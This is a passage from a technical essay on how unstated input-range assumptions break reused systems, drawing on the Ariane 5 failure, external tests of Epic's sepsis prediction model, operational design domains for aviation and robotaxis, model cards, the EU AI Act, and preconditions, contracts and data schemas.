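He proposed that engineers state every requirement and every assumption about the environment, then prove that the design meets them before anyone builds it. This method would have required a list of every variable shared with the outside world, so the customer would have had to supply the range of horizontal velocity for Ariane 5. It would also have required the conditions under which each task may run, so somebody would have written down that alignment must end at lift-off. He argued that designers who cannot prove that their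 units share no fault should use units of different designs, and he acknowledged that extra units of the same design would not have saved the flight.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the Board also criticised the missing trajectory data, the incomplete system tests and the belief that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. Its evidence supports Le Lann on the central point, since a reviewer could have read every line of the code without learning how quickly Ariane 5 would gain speed. But the analysis had already identified BH as one of seven variables at risk, and nobody had assessed that risk using the new rocket's figures.

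His claim for the method is harder to judge. INRIA had developed a method of this kind, so he was arguing partly for his own institute's work, and he could not show what it would have done on Ariane 5. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's velocities would have been valid but useless for Ariane 5. The method helps because someone has to state the assumed velocities, so the old values cannot carry over unnoticed. Other engineers later disputed whether a contract written into the software would have had the same effect.

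### The Epic sepsis model

Reviewers could at least see BH's limit in the code, as a 16-bit number. A model that learns from examples may have no line of code that shows its assumed input range, because that range depends on its training data.

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patients' records at more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis. Version 1 was a formula with fixed coefficients that produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

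Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). They evaluated the model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63.

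With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, yet it raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total. The 843 cases it caught made up about 12% of the stays with alerts, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

This case resembles Ariane 5, but the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 mixes the effect of a new hospital with the effect of a stricter test. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical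 definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two groups differed over what to predict and when.

The timing matters because the model's inputs included clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. Past records contain that order, which helps the model get the answer right, but at the bedside a useful warning has to come before the order. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults there. When the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss. The false assumption was about when information would be available, so checking whether input values fell within set limits would not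 have revealed it.

### What later versions and tests show

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, and lets each hospital retrain or adjust the model on its own records. The main independent tests appeared in 2026.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 of the model produced the alerts, while version 1 ran without showing any. Version 2 had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

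The range for version 1 is the most direct evidence here about reuse. Hospitals ran one formula with fixed coefficients, and the researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere, yet its AUC differed by almost 0.2 between sites. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports an earlier comparison of nine hospitals in which performance also varied. Part of the difference probably comes from how sick each hospital's patients are rather than where the model was developed. Sepsis is harder to tell from other illnesses in sicker patients, and the locally adjusted version 2 also did worst at the two sites made up only of specialist centres that treat them.

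Alert thresholds also transfer poorly between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set version 2's alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, with no sign of the problem on the screen.

Two other groups tested version 2. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on about 250,000 local encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and then running it without showing the scores to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, reports a test of the general version, with no local adjustment, at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine. The table gives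 two kinds of AUC. One is calculated with each hospital stay as a single prediction, and the other with individual scores, based on whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. The second is closer to what a nurse or doctor faces.

| Test of version 2 | Encounters | Adjusted locally? | AUC per stay | AUC per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (12 hours) |
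| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (8 hours) |

The benefit of local adjustment remains uncertain because none of the three groups ran the adjusted and general versions on the same patients. The gap in the last column could also reflect how Tuttle and colleagues calculated their figure, which was hour by hour into the stay. Their per-stay result is as good as some of the adjusted ones.

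False alarms remain common in all three tests. At Tufts, with the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, there were about six false alerts for each true one when researchers counted by stay, and 24 when they counted by score. Version 2 seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. Its AUC at the four health systems was still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured before the first sign of clinical suspicion. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC did not fall when researchers cut off the data before the first order for antibiotics, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the data before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

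The developer has also said that version 2's scores in the first hour are unreliable for patients who have no blood count yet. The four-system study left those scores out, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The published AUCs do not cover those patients, and a hospital that is slow to run blood counts will have more of them.

The results for version 1 should not be used to judge the current product, but they still matter to many hospitals. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organisations were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

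### Pixels on the wrong scale

A reused model can fail even when the new pictures, patients or flights are just like the old ones. Developers usually convert raw data into another form before giving it to a model, and any team that reuses the model has to convert its own data the same way.

Imagine a team that downloads a network for recognising objects in photographs. An image file stores the red brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The network's developers divided that number by 255, which gave a value x between 0 and 1, and then calculated

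z = (x − 0.485) / 0.229.

Here 0.485 is the average red value in the training pictures and 0.229 is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The step centres the values near zero, which helps training. The network received only z, so training fitted its multipliers to values between −2.12 and 2.25.

The new team copies the formula but forgets to divide by 255.

| Stored red value | z with the division | z without it |
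|---|---|---|
| 0 (no red) | −2.12 | −2.12 |
| 1 | −2.10 | 2.25 |
| 128 | 0.07 | 556.83 |
| 255 (full red) | 2.25 | 1,111.42 |

A pixel with almost no red now produces 2.25, the value that full red used to produce. Of the 256 possible pixel values, 254 give a z larger than any in the network's training data. The faulty z is 255 times the correct one plus about 538, so the mistake stretches the contrast and shifts the values upwards.

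Nothing raises an error, because the picture still has the right number of pixels. The quality of the resulting labels depends on the network, so it can't be worked out by arithmetic alone. Some designs rescale numbers between layers using each picture's own average and spread, which may undo part of the damage. Others rescale with averages stored from training, which no longer match the input.

Dividing twice is harder to detect than not dividing at all. If two programs each divide by 255, full red becomes 1 and then 0.0039, and z runs only from −2.12 to −2.10. The network receives an almost black picture, but every value is still within the old limits, so a range check that would catch the missing division would miss the double one. It would also miss a swap of the red and blue channels, since both colours use nearly the same range.

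An ordinary test score may not reveal a mistake in how pictures are prepared for a downloaded model. Many teams keep the downloaded layers and train only a new last layer on their own pictures. If one script prepares the training, test and live pictures, they all contain the same mistake. The new layer learns what it can from the distorted values, and the team may blame the mediocre test score on too little data. If only the live script contains the mistake, the test score is good but the live results are poor.

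The conversion is easy to lose because it often sits in a separate script, while the downloaded file holds only the network's multipliers. Language models similarly depend on a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces, which developers may inherit from an earlier model. To check the image network, the team can take a picture for which the original developers published the network's exact output, run it through its own software and compare the numbers. A missing division, a double division or a colour swap would almost certainly change them. A match shows that the network receives pixels in the form it was trained on, but the team still has to find out whether its own pictures resemble the training pictures.

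## How assumptions are written down

The engineers who analysed Ariane 5's guidance software knew that an oversized value of BH would raise an exception, but the unit's specification did not mention this limit. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised the specification for omitting "operational restrictions that emerge from the chosen implementation". It wanted every mission-critical device to have a "declaration of limitation", which would have recorded the limit on BH.

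A specification usually tells the supplier what the customer needs. A declaration of limitation carries information the other way. No customer had asked for BH to fit into 16 bits. The supplier chose that size, and the choice created a limit that the customer needed to know about. The Board gave no sample wording, but an entry for BH could have been short:

> While the alignment function runs, BH must stay between −32,768 and 32,767. If it leaves this range, the unit shuts down.

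The people who planned the trajectory worked with velocities, so this entry would have helped them only if somebody had also explained how BH depends on horizontal velocity and they had a reason to make the comparison. The Board therefore recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and telling reviewers explicitly about all restrictions on a device's use.

Because the assumption about BH had been lost among so many documents, the Board wanted engineers to give justification documents the same attention as code and to keep the two consistent. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to judge the substance of the arguments, instead of confirming that somebody had made the required checks.

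### The operational design domain

Engineers working on automated driving have a standard name for a written statement of this kind, the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering association, introduced the term in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), SAE defined it as the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a car that can drive itself only on dry motorways in daylight needs a document that states those limits.

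A later standard, ISO 34503, distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the real-world conditions the system may meet. The ODD is a written version of the assumed range A, while the target domain is close to the operating inputs O. Cappi and colleagues explain that nobody can fully specify the target domain. Designers have to choose an ODD as close to it as they can, and they are responsible for making sure the system is switched off outside the ODD.

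A usable entry in an operational design domain (ODD) names an attribute, its permitted range and a way of measuring it. Cappi and colleagues wrote an ODD with six numerical entries for a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Dario and colleagues later used this ODD in their monitoring experiment and assumed that the aircraft would get its position from GPS-like sensors and its attitude from inertial ones.

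| Attribute | Permitted range | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 to 5,556 m) | Position |
| Angle of descent towards the aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° | Position |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° | Position |
| Yaw, the nose's direction relative to the runway | −10° to 10° | Attitude |
| Pitch, the nose's tilt up or down | −8° to 0° | Attitude |
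| Roll, the tilt of the wings | −10° to 10° | Attitude |

The aiming point is a marked spot 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Because two of the position limits are angles, the permitted space is a cone that narrows towards the runway. At a distance d, the aircraft may be up to d × tan 4° to either side of the centreline, which is 389 metres at the far end and 10 metres at the near end. A computer can check all six numbers during the flight, and two engineers with the same readings would reach the same answer.

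The same ODD requires clear daylight and no adverse weather. It gives no range of acceptable values and no instrument for measuring them, so two engineers could disagree about whether thin cloud counts. Dario and colleagues could not check this requirement because their data included no record of weather or lighting.

Even a precise entry can have consequences that its writers may not expect. The ODD requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector can find runways but can't easily tell which one to land on. If an airport has two parallel runways 200 metres apart, an aircraft perfectly lined up with one is also inside the other's cone until its distance falls below 200 / tan 4° = 2,860 metres, or about 1.5 nautical miles. The system would be outside its domain for the first half of the approach and inside it for the second, which a pilot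 who had read only "one runway at a time" would probably not realise.

Some of these limits came from the developers' tools. Cappi and colleagues made their training pictures with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. The implementation created this restriction, as with BH's 16 bits, but here the developers wrote it into the ODD. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can produce bad weather, and called the restriction obsolete. It may be obsolete for the picture generator, but a network trained only on the earlier pictures still needs it, so an ODD has to name the version of the model it describes.

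### From weather and position to pixels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, adapted the term in the second issue of its concept paper on AI. Its definition resembles SAE's but applies to an "AI/ML constituent", the part of a larger system that contains the model. The change matters because even when an aircraft flies through weather, the model receives only a grid of numbers from a camera. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the domain through its data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios.

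Cappi and colleagues first described their image domain as every picture that could be seen while landing on an extremely large set of runways. They called this description unexploitable. It is correct, but nobody can use it to decide whether a particular picture belongs to the domain.

Position and attitude translate fairly well into pictures, because the geometry of a camera is known. For a simple camera pointed at the runway,

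width in the picture = f × actual width / distance,

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a runway 45 metres wide appears 8 pixels wide at 5,556 metres and 45 pixels wide at 1,000 metres. Suppose that an airline replaces the camera with a wide-angle one, for which f = 500. At 5,556 metres the runway now appears only 4 pixels wide. Every entry in the table still holds, but the network receives pictures unlike those it learned from. This may matter a great deal, because errors of more than two pixels in locating the runway's corners can move the estimated position by hundreds of metres, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Cappi and colleagues say that designers must take the focal length into account when they work out where the runway can appear.

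Weather is harder to translate into limits on images. Cappi and colleagues give the example of a system that should work from −5 to 40 °C, in mist or in full sun. A team could turn these conditions into ranges of brightness and contrast, but no temperature has a fixed appearance. Mist lowers an image's contrast, and so can fresh snow beside a pale runway on a clear day. A contrast limit low enough to allow the snow also lets in some mist, while a limit strict enough to keep out mist rejects clear days on which the system was meant to work. The team needs to write down why it chose its limits, since the weather entry does not determine them.

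Brightness and contrast also can't tell a runway from a motorway. To describe the content of pictures, Cappi and colleagues sorted visible features by their role in recognising a runway:

- Primary features, such as the four-sided shape and the main markings, are essential.
- Secondary features, such as tyre marks or a control tower, may help, but the model must cope without them.
- Tertiary features, such as the colour of nearby fields, should have no effect.
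- Quaternary features, such as cars or a central barrier, indicate that the object is something else.

These entries are easy for people to understand, but they do not hold at every distance. The markings that distinguish a runway from a motorway may be invisible from several kilometres away.

A list of ranges can also include far more conditions than the training data. The six numerical entries permit any combination of their values, so dividing each range into ten equal parts gives a million combinations. The 12,212 training pictures that Dario and colleagues started from could fall into at most 1.2% of them. The gaps need not be dangerous, because neighbouring combinations may look much alike, but the document alone can't show that the model works in them. Cappi and colleagues therefore attach data requirements to the ODD. The data must cover the full range of each parameter and follow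 a specified distribution within it.

Even good coverage does not show that A lies within the model scope S. An operational design domain (ODD) defines the range a test should cover, but someone still has to run the test.

### Model cards and datasheets

Most machine-learning models have no ODD. Their developers are more likely to publish a model card, a short document released with the model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card describes the model's intended uses, training data and test results. It also has a place for out-of-scope uses, an idea the researchers took partly from warning labels on toys and food. One of their examples is a warning not to give a model texts below a certain length, which states an input-range assumption as an attribute (text length) and a limit.

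Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a companion document for data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating conditions and test results. Their version is a set of questions about why the data were collected, what they contain and how to use them. One question is whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for.

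A datasheet for the invented heating model would record training temperatures of 5 to 40 °C, and an engineer in a colder town could infer from this that the model was not trained on data from −15 °C. A model card could warn directly against using the model below 5 °C. If the developers had tested it down to 2 °C, the card could instead give a wider range than the datasheet implies.

Neither format helps if developers leave the relevant part blank. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Habits may have changed since then, and counting completed sections doesn't measure how useful they are. "The model may perform poorly on unusual inputs" would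 count as a stated limitation, but it gives a user nothing to check.

Developers know how they trained a model because they did it themselves. To describe its limits, they have to test it on inputs they did not plan for, and the results make the model look worse. A voluntary format gives them little reason to do this extra testing or to publish unflattering results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

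The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, makes some of this documentation compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess loan applicants. It divides the work between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, who uses it. Four of its provisions deal with assumptions about the range of inputs a system will receive.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use that a provider gives to a deployer to describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the system's accuracy or robustness. "When appropriate", the instructions must also contain "specifications for the input data, or any other relevant information" about the data used for training, validation and testing. Because of the word "or", a provider could describe the training data without stating a permitted input range, and the deployer would have to infer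 the range from that description.

Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this but sets no numerical standard.

Article 26 requires the deployer itself to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", to the extent that it controls those data.

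Annex IV lists what belongs in the provider's technical documentation, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "specifications on input data, as appropriate". This is the closest the four provisions come to the Ariane Board's declaration. But the documentation is for the authorities, and the Act does not require the provider to give it to the deployer.

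A bank might buy a system for scoring loan applications that the provider trained on annual incomes between €0 and €200,000. The bank's form asks for monthly income, so a salary of €36,000 a year reaches the model as 3,000. Article 26 applies to the bank because it controls this input through the form it designed. But 3,000 is within the permitted range, so the bank can find the mistake only if the instructions give the period as well as the limits. If the provider recorded "income is annual" only in its technical documentation, the bank would have a duty to check the input but not the information it needed to do so.

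Article 15 deals mainly with the first claim, that the system behaves acceptably on inputs within its assumed range, although its resilience requirement goes further. Article 26 makes the deployer partly responsible for the second claim, that the system receives only such inputs. The instructions required under Article 13 link the two duties, so incomplete instructions weaken both.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until the rules apply, nobody can observe how strictly regulators will read phrases such as "when appropriate".

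### Aviation's rules are still in draft

The AI Act does not impose these articles directly on aircraft. Article 108 instead requires EU lawmakers to take the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 13 and 15, into account when they write aviation rules. EASA responded with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA was responding to a different part of the Act from the one that contains the deployer's duty in Article 26.

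EASA (2026) described its progress in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It had published the notice on 10 November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. The conference paper suggests questions for regulators to ask an applicant, including where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what people should not use the system for, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

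EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on the proposed third issue, which adds guidance on further techniques and on advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The written domain matters more in such systems, since no pilot is at hand to notice that conditions have moved outside it. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice was due in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's list of recent work in the September paper does not include such a notice.

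Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's guidance sets objectives but leaves developers to choose the tools and processes for meeting them. He proposes that developers start with how people will operate the system, define the conditions of that operation, and divide the system into functions. They then derive the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned part from the records of those steps, so a reviewer can trace an ODD entry about images back to the operation that made it necessary.

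Industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of best practice for developing aeronautical products that use AI. Cappi and colleagues, working from published accounts of the draft, report that it requires a domain to cover all foreseeable operating conditions and has categories for unusual data such as outliers, edge cases and novelties.

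The committee dates from 2019, and its publication target has moved repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) reports that the committee put a draft out for comment that August. The committee's slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting that month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. The committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting material to follow in mid-2027. For now, developers can use the draft as a guide, but they can't certify a product against a final text.

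### California's dispute over robotaxi domains

A written operational design domain (ODD) can become outdated when a company expands its service. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service in the state, already requires companies in its Deployment programme to disclose their ODDs publicly. In January 2026, as part of a wider review of its rules, it asked whether to extend this requirement to its Pilot programme and to later changes in the ODD.

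The Commission also asked about the 30-day attestation that companies make before they start a service, which is meant to ensure that a fleet has on-road experience in California before it carries passengers. It asked whether a company should make a new attestation when it changes its ODD in a way that materially affects its plans for passenger safety. The Commission gave the addition of a new type of road, such as freeways, as an example of a change that might call for one.

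Waymo (2026), which runs tens of thousands of paid robotaxi trips a day in California, opposed both ideas in its response. It argued that a second public disclosure was unnecessary because the DMV already publishes a description of every permitted company's ODD. It said companies should be free to notify the Commission's staff voluntarily when they expand their service area. Waymo also argued that the original reason for the attestation did not apply to companies already operating, because their vehicles had already gained on-road experience. It accepted the requirement for new entrants with new driving systems, but not for "expansions and other incremental modifications".

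The argument about duplication is reasonable in that a second copy of the same description would add work and no information. But the public needs to know how and when the ODD changed, as well as what it is now. Suppose a company adds night driving in March and its cars have more collisions in April. A researcher would need dated versions of the ODD to see that the two may be connected. The DMV's page would meet this need if it kept a dated history with enough detail, but Waymo's response does not address whether it does.

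Waymo's argument about experience is weaker, because it treats experience as a property of the company. As with Ariane 4's flights, a record is evidence only about the conditions it came from, and a million trips on city streets include no merging at freeway speed. Whether a new attestation is justified therefore depends on how much the new conditions overlap with the old ones. Ten more streets in a familiar district add almost nothing new, so a full attestation for each would be wasteful. A first move onto freeways or into snow introduces conditions that the earlier trips never tested. A rule that applied only when a company added a new kind of road, weather or speed would avoid most of the burden that Waymo objects to. The company would still have to decide what counts as new, and it has an interest in calling a change incremental.

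### Assumptions that nobody noticed

All these documents can record only the assumptions that somebody has recognised. If Cloudflare's programmers had listed their assumptions on a form, they would probably have included the limit of 200 features, which they had chosen themselves, but not the assumption that the database query would have access to only one database.

Listing the conditions in which a system may be used, rather than those in which it may not, can reduce the problem, because a list of exclusions permits everything that nobody thought to exclude. If the heating model's instructions say "do not use during heatwaves", they appear to allow a reading of −999 from a broken sensor. If they say "use only from 5 to 40 °C", they exclude that reading, even though nobody had a broken sensor in mind.

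A written list of assumptions protects only against unforeseen values of the attributes it names. A permitted temperature range excludes any temperature outside it, including those nobody foresaw, but it can't exclude an unforeseen change in a building's insulation. An author could add "and nothing else has changed", but nobody could check that entry. Uber's written conditions for its test cars had a similar gap. They covered roads, speeds, weather and hours, but not the software's reliance on crossings to predict where pedestrians would go.

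Waymo's own filing contains a more recent example. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened many traffic lights in San Francisco. The cars' designers had planned for dark signals. The cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. That evening the cars sent far more requests than usual, so the answers came late and some cars stood still at junctions. An operational design domain (ODD) that listed "dark traffic lights" as a permitted condition would have been accurate for each car, but it would have left out how many cars across the fleet could need help at the same time.

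These documents are worth publishing because outsiders may notice assumptions that the authors no longer see. A new operator can ask what happens if all the lights go out, and an engineer from another project can ask how fast the rocket will fly. But readers can question a written assumption more easily than they can notice a missing one. Records of accidents, near misses and operators' interventions can supply some of the missing entries, because they cover events that the designers may not have thought to list.

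## Assumptions written as executable checks

Someone who reads "use only from 5 to 40 °C" still has to remember it on the day a broken sensor sends −999. A program can make the comparison every time. In the heating firm's software, the rule takes one line ahead of the formula:

```
require 5 <= T <= 40
demand = 50 - 1.2 * T
```

If the temperature T is outside the range, the program reports an error and does not run the second line. Programmers call the first line a precondition, a condition that must hold when one piece of software calls another for the called software to behave as promised.

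The way a range check is written can determine whether it catches a missing reading. A sensor that has no reading may send NaN ("not a number"), and the comparisons <, >, ≤ and ≥ are always false for NaN. A check that rejects a reading T if T < 5 or T > 40 therefore lets NaN through, while one that accepts T only if 5 ≤ T ≤ 40 stops it.

The precondition enforces only the assumed range A, not the model scope S. It rejects 2 °C, where the model's answer was good enough, and accepts 22 °C from a thermometer someone has moved to the boiler room. On a cold day the firm now gets an error instead of a number it has no reason to trust.

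### Contracts and how they fit together

A contract is a pair, an assumption and a guarantee: if the inputs satisfy the assumption, the outputs satisfy the guarantee. One contract for the heating model is

if 5 ≤ T ≤ 40, then 2 ≤ demand ≤ 44.

The two limits on demand are the formula's values at 40 °C and 5 °C. Below 5 °C the output may still be right, but the contract doesn't guarantee it. A contract also helps people locate a fault. If T was −15, the fault is in whatever sent that temperature, but if T was 20 and the output was 90, the fault is in the model.

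Arithmetic guarantees that the output lies between 2 and 44, but not that it matches the heat the building needs. After the owners insulate the building, the model still satisfies its contract, but its predictions are too high.

Now suppose the model's output goes to a boiler controller designed for demands from 0 to 40 kW. Two components are compatible only if everything the first may output is within the range the second assumes. These two are not compatible, because the model may output anything from 2 to 44 kW. Its output, 50 − 1.2T, exceeds 40 kW when the temperature is below about 8.3 °C. On a 6 °C morning, the temperature is within the model's range and the model outputs 42.8 kW, as its guarantee allows, but this is above the controller's limit. Both teams' tests can still pass, because one team tests temperatures from 5 to 40 °C and the other tests demands from 0 to 40 kW.

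The firm could cap the output at 40 kW. The components would then fit, but at 5 °C the building would get only 40 of the 44 kW it needs. The firm could instead raise the model's lower limit to 8.4 °C, but then it would have no prediction on the coldest mornings. Neither option is attractive, but by comparing the two ranges on paper, the firm can discover the choice before anyone installs the boiler.

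The sensor's output doesn't match the model's expected input either, since the sensor can emit −999. A check between them solves this by accepting any number and passing on only those from 5 to 40. But the check can also output an error, which another component has to handle. Cloudflare's servers checked whether there were more than 200 features, but the only code that handled the resulting error was an instruction that stopped the program.

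*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists incompatible assumptions among the reasons why separately verified components can form an untrustworthy system. Its examples show that an assumption can also become false after it is checked. A robot's planner may choose an action assuming that the brakes are strong enough and the position estimate is up to date, but a worn part or a delayed message can make that assumption false before the robot moves.

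### The dispute over Ariane 5

Flight 501 failed because a value called BH did not fit into 16 bits. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the underlying mistake was to reuse a component with no precise specification attached. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in preconditions, so he had a stake in the answer. The article does not blame the engineers for leaving BH unprotected, because their analysis was right for Ariane 4, and engineers who have proved that something can't happen need not spend computing time on checking for it. The fault, for Jézéquel and Meyer, was that the code contained no trace of the limit. They proposed a precondition on the conversion routine:

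```
horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" concludes that a written precondition would probably have prevented the 1996 Ariane 5 crash, and gives three reasons. Testers can switch on precondition checks, so a test might have caught the error. The check could also have stayed on in flight, although limits on computing time would probably have ruled this out. The paper's main reason is that preconditions become part of the documentation, and any competent quality team would have compared every call with them.

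Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, was not persuaded. He wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, and he pointed out that the third reason depends on a chain of events:

1. The programmers write the precondition, although they believe that the overflow can't occur.
2. They write it correctly.
3. People who understand the whole rocket read the code.
4. They examine this condition closely, among a great many others.
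5. They have Ariane 5's trajectory to compare it with.

His best evidence on the second step was the precondition Jézéquel and Meyer had published. It applies to an integer, but the unit failed while converting a floating-point number into an integer, so the program would have failed before reaching the check. The precondition also has no lower limit, so it would accept −40,000, which is too low to fit into 16 bits.

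The right limit is not obvious, because programs often rescale a quantity before storing it. In a small example by Garlington, 25 becomes 32,767, the largest number that fits. An input of 30 would become about 39,320 and overflow, but a programmer who had set the input limit at 32,767, based on the storage size, would have let it through.

The fifth step damages the claim most. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a reviewer at the supplier would have had nothing to compare the limit with. The same gap weakens the argument from testing, since a precondition can't fail in a test that never uses the new trajectory. Leaving the check on in flight would not have helped by itself, because a violated precondition raises an exception, which would have shut the unit down just as the overflow did.

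If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 33%. For the answer to be "probably yes", each step would need a chance of about 87%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the steps aren't independent, because a team careful enough to write the condition might also have asked for the trajectory. Garlington claimed only that there was insufficient evidence for "probably yes", and he was right.

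The article had called contracts a requirement for effective reuse, but Jézéquel later made a weaker claim. He wrote on a web page that contracts alone were neither sufficient nor necessary, and that the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new. Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada whose comments appear on the same page, thought that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, and that no language can force people to take it.

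Gillon raised a further objection in a Usenet discussion with Meyer (Meyer and Gillon, 2000), noting that the project had reused a complete hardware unit, not a piece of software. Engineers who install a sealed unit never call its conversion routine, so they would have had no reason to read a precondition inside it. They needed a condition on the whole unit, stated in terms of the rocket's velocity. The declaration of limitation that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked for could have supplied one.

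Garlington proposed testing the unit as part of the complete system. A test with the real trajectory has an important advantage over a precondition, because the unit will fail even if nobody suspected BH beforehand. But this test needs working equipment or software, whereas a precondition takes one line of code, and an engineer can compare it with a planned trajectory years earlier. Jézéquel and Meyer were right that the limit belonged where the next user would look for it, but it would have done nothing until somebody compared it with the new rocket's trajectory, and no one had been given that job.

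### A five-line schema and three bad records

A schema states conditions that data must meet, much as a precondition states what must be true before a procedure runs. Databases have long enforced simple rules of this kind, such as requiring that a field not be empty, but machine learning data often arrive without any. *PrismaDV* (2026) links this to the practice of collecting data first and analysing them later, which leaves each program to interpret the stored data in its own way. Corrupted data can then spread unnoticed until something fails in production.

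Suppose the heating firm collects hourly records from its buildings so that it can retrain the model. It writes this schema, in which every field is compulsory:

```
building    text
hour        whole number, 0 to 23
outdoor_c   number, 5 to 40
boiler      "ran" or "idle"
heat_kw     number, 0 to 50
```

Three bad records then arrive from a building whose only source of heat is its boiler.

| building | hour | outdoor_c | boiler | heat_kw | Result |
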